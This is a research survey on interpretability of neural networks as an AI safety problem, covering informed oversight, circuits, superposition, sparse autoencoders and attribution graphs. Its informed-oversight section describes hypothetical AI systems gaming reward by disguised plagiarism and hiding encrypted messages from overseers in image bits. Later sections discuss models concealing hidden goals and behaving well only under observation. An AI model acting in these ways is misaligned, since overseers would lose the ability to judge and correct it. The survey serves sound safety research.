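# Intelligibility and Interpretability of Advanced AI as a Safety Problem

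## What did Everitt, Lea and Hutter mean by intelligibility in 2018?

Intelligibility, in the study of AI safety, is the degree to which people can understand why an AI system decides as it does. A modern AI system is hard to understand because engineers write its training procedure, not its decision rules. Training produces a neural network, a very large set of numbers that turns inputs into outputs. An engineer can read every number and still not know why the system turned down a loan or misread a photograph. Two fields address this problem. Explainable AI consists of methods, mostly for narrow systems, that give people reasons for a model's output. Mechanistic interpretability, the younger field, studies the internal representations and computations that produce a network's behaviour.

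In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) listed intelligibility as one of seven main problems collected from the research agendas of the time. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that matches or surpasses human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. No such system existed in 2018. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. AGI worried them because, by this definition, if two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. They also warned that a complete blueprint of an AGI might not be enough to predict what it would do.

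Everitt, Lea and Hutter wrote only briefly about intelligibility. They asked how we can build agents whose decisions we can understand, but did not say what would count as understanding. They pointed to two items on other people's research agendas, "explainable decisions" and "informed oversight", and most of what the word meant in 2018 has to be inferred from those items.

### Explainable decisions and informed oversight

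Explainable decisions are one of nine research opportunities that *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) lists for people who build computer systems. It defines a decision as explainable if one can identify the properties of the input that were responsible for the output and can answer "what-if" questions about it. A doctor might ask which features of an organ in an X-ray, such as its size or position, led to a diagnosis, and whether the diagnosis would change if those features were slightly different. Stoica and colleagues distinguished this from "interpretable", which for them meant that the output makes sense to an expert in the expert's own terms. They proposed a system that records a computation and can replay it on altered inputs. For instance, one could find the cause of a false alarm in a video security system by masking regions of the image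 until the alarm signal weakens. They had regulators, hospitals and courts in mind. Everitt and colleagues remarked that in this agenda the connection to AGI had "all but vanished".

The problem of informed oversight comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* how to train a system so that its actions help an overseer judge its performance accurately. The system is trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In this case, the reward is a human's rating of what the system has done.

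Their example is a system that has to write original novels, which a human reads and rates. The system could copy an existing book and disguise it with a simple rewriting scheme, so that a text search finds nothing. The human would spot the theft at once with the two books side by side, but does not know which book to compare. The copied novel gets the same rating as a good original, and copying is much easier than writing, so training favours copying. The human is more intelligent than the system but lacks one piece of information that the system has.

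*Informed oversight*, a wiki entry by jessicat (2016), states this more formally. An overseer *B* gives an agent *A* the reward *B(y)* for an output *y* whose true worth is *U(y)*. Rewarding *A* by *B(y)* is as good as rewarding it by *U(y)* if *B(y)* is an efficient estimate relative to *A*, which means roughly that *A* cannot predict the overseer's errors and exploit them. The plagiarised novel breaks this condition because *B(y)* is too high and *A* has the information that would show this. An overseer who knows less than the agent about nearly every subject, as people might with an AGI, is always in this position and sees results that training has selected for looking good.

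Making the overseer smarter does not always help. Taylor and colleagues also imagine a system that draws pictures of cats and hides encrypted messages to a third party in the least significant bits of the image. Without the third party's private key, the overseer cannot tell these bits from the random ones in an ordinary picture. As one remedy, they discuss having the system submit a report with every action, such as a list of the books a story draws on, and rewarding the report for being informative even when it lowers the story's score. They admit that they do not know what kind of report would expose misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet. Transparency might also help, by letting the overseer evaluate the system's internal reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself.

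So the survey put a request for reasons and a defence against deception under the same heading, even though a method can fully satisfy the Berkeley item without helping at all with MIRI's.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a large calculation made of many small ones, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the previous layer's output. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the brightness of the pixels and the last layer gives a score for each possible label.

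Training adjusts the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that part of a network produces while processing an input, so it changes with every input. A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

### What the survey offered as solutions

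Everitt and colleagues spent about four pages on ways of giving an AGI the right goals, and one six-sentence paragraph on solutions for intelligibility. They begin that paragraph by saying that finding out what a deep network has learned is "infamously hard", then name a handful of works that had made some progress.

One of these, *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018), studies an agent's behaviour without examining its network. It is a psychology laboratory built inside a 3D video game, where the agent stands in front of a simulated monitor and answers by looking at the right spot, much as a monkey does in an eye-tracking experiment. The researchers, at the AI company DeepMind, argued that success in ordinary game environments doesn't reveal which abilities an agent is using, since most tasks allow several strategies. Psychologists had faced the same problem with people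 and addressed it with controlled tests of one faculty at a time. In Psychlab, an agent named UNREAL had worse visual acuity than humans at the same screen resolution and learned faster about large targets than about small ones. The team then gave it a simple model of foveal vision, in which sight is sharpest at the centre of gaze. Its performance then improved on the laboratory tests and on laser-tag games that had played no part in the diagnosis. This was a real gain in understanding the agent, though it was limited to eyesight.

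In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) looked inside a deep Q-network (DQN), which plays Atari games by estimating how much future reward each move will bring. They recorded the 512 activations of its last hidden layer in each of 120,000 game states. They then used a technique called t-SNE to map the states so that those with similar activations lay close together, and coloured the map by facts about the game, such as the position of the ball or the oxygen left in a submarine.

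In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the map showed a two-stage plan. The agent carved a tunnel through the left side of the wall and then kept the ball above the bricks for as long as it could. One cluster consisted of states in which a bug let the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The network had grouped these states by what they led to and assigned them values as high as those of states with a finished tunnel. In Seaquest, where the player has to rescue divers and shoot enemies, the method exposed a failure. The agent scored about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts. A diver within reach did not raise its estimate of future reward, and in some states it mistook the diver for an enemy and shot at it. The game rewards a hit immediately but a rescue only after six divers, which makes rescue much harder to learn.

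For image classifiers, the survey cites *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah and colleagues. Their method starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to raise the activation of a chosen neuron. Without constraints, this produces a kind of optical illusion for networks, full of high-frequency patterns not found in photographs, so most of the work is in choosing constraints that keep the image natural. The results can correct a hasty interpretation. One neuron seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, until a more varied set of images showed that it responded mostly to fur texture (it also responded to a spoon of similar colour and texture). A companion post, Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes how the layers build on one another, from edges to textures, then patterns and parts of objects. But some neurons did not correspond to a single coherent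 concept, such as one that responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars.

The survey's paragraph ends by mentioning attempts to explain what text and speech networks have learned, with three references but no detail. Work on language in those years often used probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a chosen property from a model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers used probes to test whether a layer carried information about syntax or sentence length. Others inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks or brackets.

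None of these projects examined what a system was trying to achieve or whether it was hiding anything. The Atari agent's objective, the game score, was already known. Taylor and colleagues had similarly said that the transparency research of 2016 had not yet addressed highly capable systems that might manipulate their supervisors or get round their checks.

### Explainable AI at the time

Outside AGI safety, "intelligible" had a more modest meaning. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) defines a system as intelligible if it is clear which factors caused its action, so that users can predict how it would have acted in a changed situation, and if they can control it effectively by interacting with it. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, had already distinguished two ways to achieve this in 2016. One is transparency, where a person can follow the workings of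 the model itself, as with a short list of rules for a medical prediction. The other is explanation after the fact, which adds an account of what the model did without making the model less opaque.

The first route was difficult with deep networks, and the best-known methods took the second. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, takes one case, makes many small changes to the input and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a weighted sum of a few inputs that approximates the model near that case. The weights are the explanation. Taylor and colleagues doubted that methods that treat the model as a black box would scale to highly capable systems.

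A saliency map does something similar for images. It measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and shows the most sensitive pixels as bright spots. Zahavy and colleagues used such maps to show that their agent's estimates depended partly on the digits of the score display, a likely reason it performed poorly on the second screen of Breakout.

Later in 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues used a simple test to check how far such maps can be trusted. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, which wipes out what the network has learned, and drew the maps again. A map that explains the trained network should change drastically. Some kinds of map barely changed, so they had little to do with what the network had learned. Barez and colleagues add that different methods in this family can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

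Even a faithful local explanation has a limit, which a small example brings out. Suppose that a bank scores loan applicants by the formula

score = income × (1 − debt),

with income and debt both on a scale from 0 to 1. The local explanation consists of two slopes, which state how fast the score moves when one input changes and the other stays put. The slope for income is 1 − debt, and the slope for debt is −income.

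| Applicant | Income | Debt | Score | Slope for income | Slope for debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

Debt matters more for applicant A, because paying off 0.1 of debt adds 0.08 to the score, while 0.1 of extra income adds only 0.05. For applicant B, income matters more, and the same changes add 0.03 and 0.09. Both explanations are correct, but anyone who treated A's slopes as the bank's general policy would predict a score of 0.47 for B, when the formula gives 0.27. An explanation that is correct for one applicant can be wrong for another, even when the formula has only two inputs and one multiplication.

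### Three different aims

The single word "intelligibility" covers at least three aims, and they need very different evidence.

An explanation of a decision covers one case that has already occurred. For example, when a bank rejects an application, the applicant wants to know why, and a local method can explain the rejection if it is faithful to the model.

Noticing a warning sign requires less detail and more coverage. An overseer wants a signal, in the behaviour or the activations, that something may be wrong and deserves a closer look. The Seaquest maps provided one when they showed the agent shooting at a diver. Such a signal can be useful even if it misses some problems and raises some false alarms.

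Ruling out a hidden goal is much harder, because it requires a claim about inputs that nobody has tried. A hidden goal is an objective that shapes what a system does without its overseers knowing about it. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Taylor and colleagues also argued that a system with a faulty objective has an incentive to conceal it if the system knows its programmers would repair the fault. We would therefore expect such a system to behave well under observation.

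The loan formula shows what success would look like. Debt never exceeds 1, so the slope for income is never negative, and no applicant, seen or unseen, can lose points by earning more. Knowing the whole mechanism guarantees this, which explaining individual cases could not do, however many were explained. Nobody in 2018 could write down such a mechanism for a large network, and mechanistic interpretability began as an attempt to recover it from the weights and activations.

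## How do researchers take a neural network apart?

An early target was InceptionV1, an image classifier. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made what they called three speculative claims about networks of this kind. The first is that a network's basic units are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents as directions in its activations. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as two parts of one neuron to one part of another, and the simplest case is a single neuron. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which carry out identifiable computations. The third, for which they had only anecdotal evidence, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

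Their best example is a family of curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at one particular angle. Earlier layers contain cruder curve detectors. The weights from a crude detector to a full one form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position in the image, and the large positive weights in that grid lie along a curve. The full detector therefore activates when short pieces of curve line up in the right places, while crude detectors for the opposite angle suppress it. To test this account, the team set all the weights by hand according to their description of the algorithm, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the trained ones. They could not rule out that some rare second kind of image also activates the detectors.

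Other neurons responded to unrelated things, as *Feature Visualization* had already reported. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic, and gave the example of one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and the weight doesn't show which of them matter. The team also saw how such neurons can arise. One layer had a clean car detector, which responded to windows above and wheels below. The next layer had no such detector, and the car feature was spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. The team called this superposition, and suggested that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

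### Induction heads

Today's large language models are mostly transformers. For every token in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so later layers can use it. The layers alternate between two kinds. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain ordinary neurons and work on each token separately. Attention layers move information between tokens. They consist of attention heads, and each head scores the tokens so far for relevance to the current one, then copies information mainly from those with the highest scores.

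The best-known circuit in a language model uses two attention heads to continue a repeated pattern. In an example from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and the circuit makes "sat" more likely to come next.

1. At the first "sat", a head in an early layer copies information from the previous token. The stream at "sat" now also records that "cat" came just before.
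2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer looks for a token whose stream records that "cat" came before it. It finds "sat".
3. The later head copies "sat" into the stream at the current position, which raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

The later head is the induction head. The circuit needs two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, the first "sat" and the second "cat" share no information until the earlier head has done its copying. The rule works for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running a model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help.

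They thought that these heads might explain most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict later tokens better than early ones because it has more text to go on. Part of the evidence came from ablation, the removal of a component from a running model to see what changes. They ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times across 34 transformers. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational, as induction heads and in-context learning appeared together during a short stretch early in training. Later work partly filled this gap. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports an experiment on Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. Stopping 1% of its induction heads from attending in the induction pattern hurt performance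 about as much as removing those heads entirely. This supports the account of how the heads work on pattern-matching tasks, which is a narrower claim than that they explain most in-context learning.

### Superposition

Researchers could follow this circuit by studying whole attention heads. The MLP layers were more difficult, because in language models it is rare for a neuron to have a single clean meaning. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the reason in a network small enough to understand completely. In the notation of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses the same model, it computes

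h = Wx,  y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here x lists the strengths of the features, which the network has to store in h, a shorter list of activations. The network then uses h to compute y, an estimate of x. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets.

Suppose that the network stores three features in two neurons. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with the three directions 120° apart, like the arms of a three-pointed star:

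w₁ = (1, 0),  w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87),  w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The first neuron now takes part in all three features, which makes it polysemantic. To read a feature back, the network multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the products. A direction gives 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others. With the offsets at zero, the results are:

| Features on, at strength 1 | Activations | Readouts | After ReLU |
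|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is on, setting the negative numbers to zero recovers it exactly. When two are on, the network recovers both at half strength. When all three are on, they cancel out, and the network gives the same output as it does when none are on.

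The scheme is therefore worthwhile if features are rarely on together. If each of the three features is on in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are on in only about 0.03% of inputs. A network that gave the first two features a neuron each and dropped the third would fail on the 1% of inputs that contain the third. If each feature is instead on in half of inputs, still independently, two or more are on in half of all inputs, and the overlap causes many errors.

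Elhage and colleagues found that training alone produces this trade. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Larger networks have far more room, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results apply to real networks, and in 2026 researchers challenged the hypothesis itself.

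### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does store its features this way, someone who knew the directions could read them off. Nobody knows them in advance, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find them. It takes a layer's activations x and computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e),  x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

The first step, the encoder, turns the activations into a much longer list f, with one number for the strength of each candidate feature. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the activations as x̂. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds these directions together in proportion to their strengths. The lists b_e and b_d are offsets. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

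‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|fᵢ|.

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones, so it punishes inaccuracy. The second term adds up the strengths of all the features and so punishes the use of many at once. Without it, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations from any jumble of directions. (Training also has to stop the autoencoder from cheating with tiny strengths and very long directions.)

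The number λ sets the penalty for using a feature. Suppose that the true activations contain one feature at strength a, and that the autoencoder has already learned its direction. Its estimate f of the strength then minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, the estimate for a feature of strength 1 is 0.9, and the estimate for a feature of strength 0.1 is zero. A higher λ gives shorter lists of features, which are easier to read but leave more out.

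In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried this on a transformer with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders of several sizes on eight billion sets of activations and concentrated on one with 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron matched the feature, and the closest one responded to a mixture of foreign languages. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the team held the feature at its maximum after the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", the model produced Arabic script instead of continuing to count.

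This was a hand-picked case, so one of the researchers also scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even guess what it stood for. The median feature scored 12, and any score above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The team also ran the method on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, much as Adebayo had done with saliency maps. The shuffled model gave almost no features they could make sense of, apart from those for single tokens, so the original model's features reflect what it learned in training.

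It is less certain how much of the layer the features explain. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the rebuilt ones, the model kept 79% of the predictive performance it would lose if the layer were deleted. With 131,072 features, the figure rose to 94.5%. The list of features also depends on the autoencoder's size, because larger autoencoders split features into several. One feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in the 4,096-feature version and more in a larger one.

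Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, next studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on its residual stream, halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, so about 12 million were active at least once. One feature in the smallest autoencoder responded to mistakes in computer code. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active on division by zero.

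The team tested whether such features affect the output by steering, which means fixing a feature at a chosen strength while the model runs. When they turned up the code-error feature, the model reported an error in a correct program. Turning the feature well below zero made the model give the result that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. In the most famous case, they set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

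However, the names of features can be misleading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the bridge feature's activations occur on text unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues agree that weak activations are less specific, but reply that strong ones have the most influence on what the model does. They also found features related to deception and power-seeking, but warned against reading much into them, since a model can represent lying without lying. An overseer could treat such a feature as a warning sign, but finding one doesn't show that the model has a hidden goal. Failing to find one doesn't rule out a hidden goal either, because the list of features is incomplete.

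Two features that look alike can do different things. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes a model that activated two features when asked for the colour of grass, both of which seemed to be about green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect on it. The second feature was about the numerical codes that web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed that feature, the model gave the code for blue.

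Anthropic still used sparse autoencoders in 2026, although later tests had raised doubts about them. A practical problem is that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a way to reduce this number by averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of the conversation and training the autoencoder on the averages. An AI judge preferred the resulting features to ordinary ones as a description of a turn 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out a given turn from ten (74% against 95%), because ordinary features often name specific words in it.

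### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't explain how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes in detail a method for tracing these connections, which Anthropic published in March 2025. The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what the MLP layers calculate from their input activations, rather than the activations themselves. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the MLP neurons gives a replacement model with more readable parts.

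For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts, which excluded those the original got wrong or was very confident about. To study a single prompt, the team therefore adds a correction wherever the two models differ, so that the outputs match exactly. These corrections appear in the final graph as "error nodes". Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much the features miss. The team also reuses the original model's attention patterns, which set how much each attention head draws on each token.

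After these steps, the influence of one feature on another is the strength of the first feature times a weight. An attribution graph draws features as points and these influences as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the points that matter least to the output. Typically a tenth of the points remain, and they explain four-fifths of the behaviour that the full graph explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

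*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have reached this answer by working out that Dallas is in Texas, or by having memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. These two paths meet at features that favour saying "Austin". A shortcut also leads from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas, so the model was both working out the answer and relying on memory.

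The graph describes the replacement model, and the original might work differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore checked it by changing groups of features in the original model:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
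| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last change is the most persuasive. The team took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland and put them into the prompt about Dallas, and the model then gave the capital of California. If the model had only been repeating a memorised sentence about Dallas, the swap should not have worked.

Another graph showed the model planning a rhyme. In a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined.

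Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The graphs always omit why an attention head looked where it did, because the method fixes where each head looks and traces only what it copies. For an induction head, a graph would show "sat" being copied to the second "cat" but not how the head found "sat". A graph also covers only one prompt, like the slopes for a single loan applicant, so it can help to explain a decision but cannot support a claim about untested prompts.

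### Training networks to be legible

All these methods try to make sense of a finished network. The alternative is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. Bricken and colleagues first tried this by forcing most neurons to stay inactive at any one time. This removed superposition, but the neurons still had several meanings, so the researchers gave up on the approach.

They explain the failure with a model that has one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about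 0.69. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even though the neuron isn't storing overlapping directions.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. Barez and colleagues class weight-sparse training among the methods for "interpretability by design". The OpenAI team then cut each model down to the part it needed for a simple task. The remaining circuits were often small enough to follow connection by connection, with neurons that stood for recognisable concepts. At a given size, models with fewer nonzero weights were easier to understand but predicted text less well. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping them understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while the leading language models have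 billions or trillions.

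## How much of a network can be explained, and is a full account within reach?

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, makes the best-known case for setting ambitious goals in interpretability. Amodei wants a "brain scan" for AI models, a check-up that would very probably reveal a tendency to lie, a drive for power or a weakness to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training). Developers would scan a model, treat the problems they found and scan it again. Amodei bet strongly that this would be possible within five to ten years. Anthropic's own target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

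Amodei's main argument concerns deception. Because a deceptive model would behave well under observation, he compared behavioural tests to asking people whether they are terrorists. It is also hard to prove that the danger is real while nobody can detect deceptive thoughts inside a model. He feared that AI would advance faster than interpretability, which he acknowledged had far to go. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the roughly 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet covered at most about 3% of them.

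Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once held a similar view. In May 2025, he argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current research will not produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. He thinks the usual argument for interpretability applies a double standard, because people rightly point out that a clever model can fake good behaviour but overlook equally deep problems with inspecting its internals. The tools make errors, and researchers have no list of a model's true features to check them against. It is also very hard to show that a network contains no circuit for deception, because researchers may have missed it. Nanda is not very confident in this forecast, partly because he cannot predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

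He still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several, because it may fail in different cases from the others. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20% of deceptive models and a check of their activations misses 30%. If the two fail independently, only 6% of deceptive models get past both. If they tend to fail on the same models, as many as 20% could get past both, in which case the activation check would add nothing. Nanda discussed this more modest ambition in a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, who suggests in his summary that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help, as long as other techniques fill the gaps.

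### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler method

Since nobody has a list of true features, one way to judge a sparse autoencoder is by whether it helps with a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Nanda's team, tried this in 2025 on detecting harmful requests. They used Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from Google, to compare a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations at one layer, with a sparse probe, which uses only a few features from an autoencoder.

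The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and deliberately made the task difficult. Some harmful requests were wrapped in jailbreaks, and some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless wrappers that were not in the training data. The researchers expected the sparse probes to do better on this test because a probe built from a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training prompts.

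Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring 0.999. The score is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher rating than a random harmless one. A probe that used a single feature could not fit the training prompts. A sparse probe with about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

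Part of the reason is that the autoencoder loses information. When the team trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. This result does not show whether the autoencoder failed to find a single concept of harmful intent or the model has none. Smith and colleagues also came to doubt that even a perfect autoencoder should do better than a linear probe on the real activations.

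The autoencoder did help them in another way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One feature separated the two classes well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team corrected this flaw before running the comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probe too. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such flaws about as well with simple methods. They also compared the two kinds of probe on many other datasets, and sparse probes rarely did better.

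Researchers know the true features when they create the data themselves. In such a test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of the features. Artificial data may differ from real activations in ways that matter, but the result makes it harder to treat an autoencoder's features as the ones the model itself uses.

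Linear probes are limited too, because training them requires labelled examples. People can supply these for harmful requests but not for a hidden goal that nobody has thought of. This is why the DeepMind team kept autoencoders as a tool for exploration, though it gave research on them a lower priority.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. According to a standard analysis, activity in parts of its brain predicted the emotions in the pictures. But the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 regions would pass by chance.

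*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Bricken and colleagues found few meaningful features in their shuffled one-layer model, but later work found apparently interpretable features in other transformers with random weights. Researchers therefore need to repeat the shuffled-model control for each new model and method.

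The paper turns this control into a statistical test. Researchers apply the same method to the real network and to *B* copies with random weights. If *k* of the copies score at least as well as the real network, the result is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, p is about 0.01 if none of them matches the real network and about 0.11 if ten do. By the usual convention, only results with p below 0.05 count as significant. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the real network.

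The paper applies the test to BERT, an older language model from Google, using 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. No layer did significantly better than the randomised copies, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test.

A probe can succeed even on a network with random weights, because the network scrambles the text but still carries information about which words it contains. The probe can then learn that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that training put it there or that the model uses it. This may not matter to an overseer who only wants a warning sign, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know how the model reaches a decision.

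Comparison with random networks catches only the crudest errors. A harder problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. Suppose a network answers correctly as long as either of two components, A or B, is working. One researcher claims that A produces the answer, removes everything except A, and sees that the answer is still correct. Another does the same with B. Both claims pass a common test of circuits, but both are wrong. Showing this requires removing only A, then restoring A and removing only B, and seeing that the answer stays correct each time.

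The paper therefore asks researchers to state which questions about the network an explanation should answer, and how often its answers are wrong. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them. More demanding interventions can rule some of them out. One kind replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped Texas for California. Even then, a rival explanation may score equally well.

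Sparse autoencoders have a version of this problem. Barez and colleagues list instability among the method's failure modes, since training from different random starting values can produce different features. If two autoencoders reconstruct the same activations equally well from different features, we cannot tell from their accuracy which set the model uses, or whether it uses either.

### DeepMind's change of course

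In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. The team was disappointed with its own progress and that of others. The error in sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away. When a researcher removes one part of a network, other parts compensate. Most of the methods also work poorly on models that reason at length and act over many steps.

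The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and it criticised how it had measured progress. It had managed to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, but could not say what the smaller error meant for anything it cared about. It now starts from a concrete task, such as finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model, and tries the simplest methods first.

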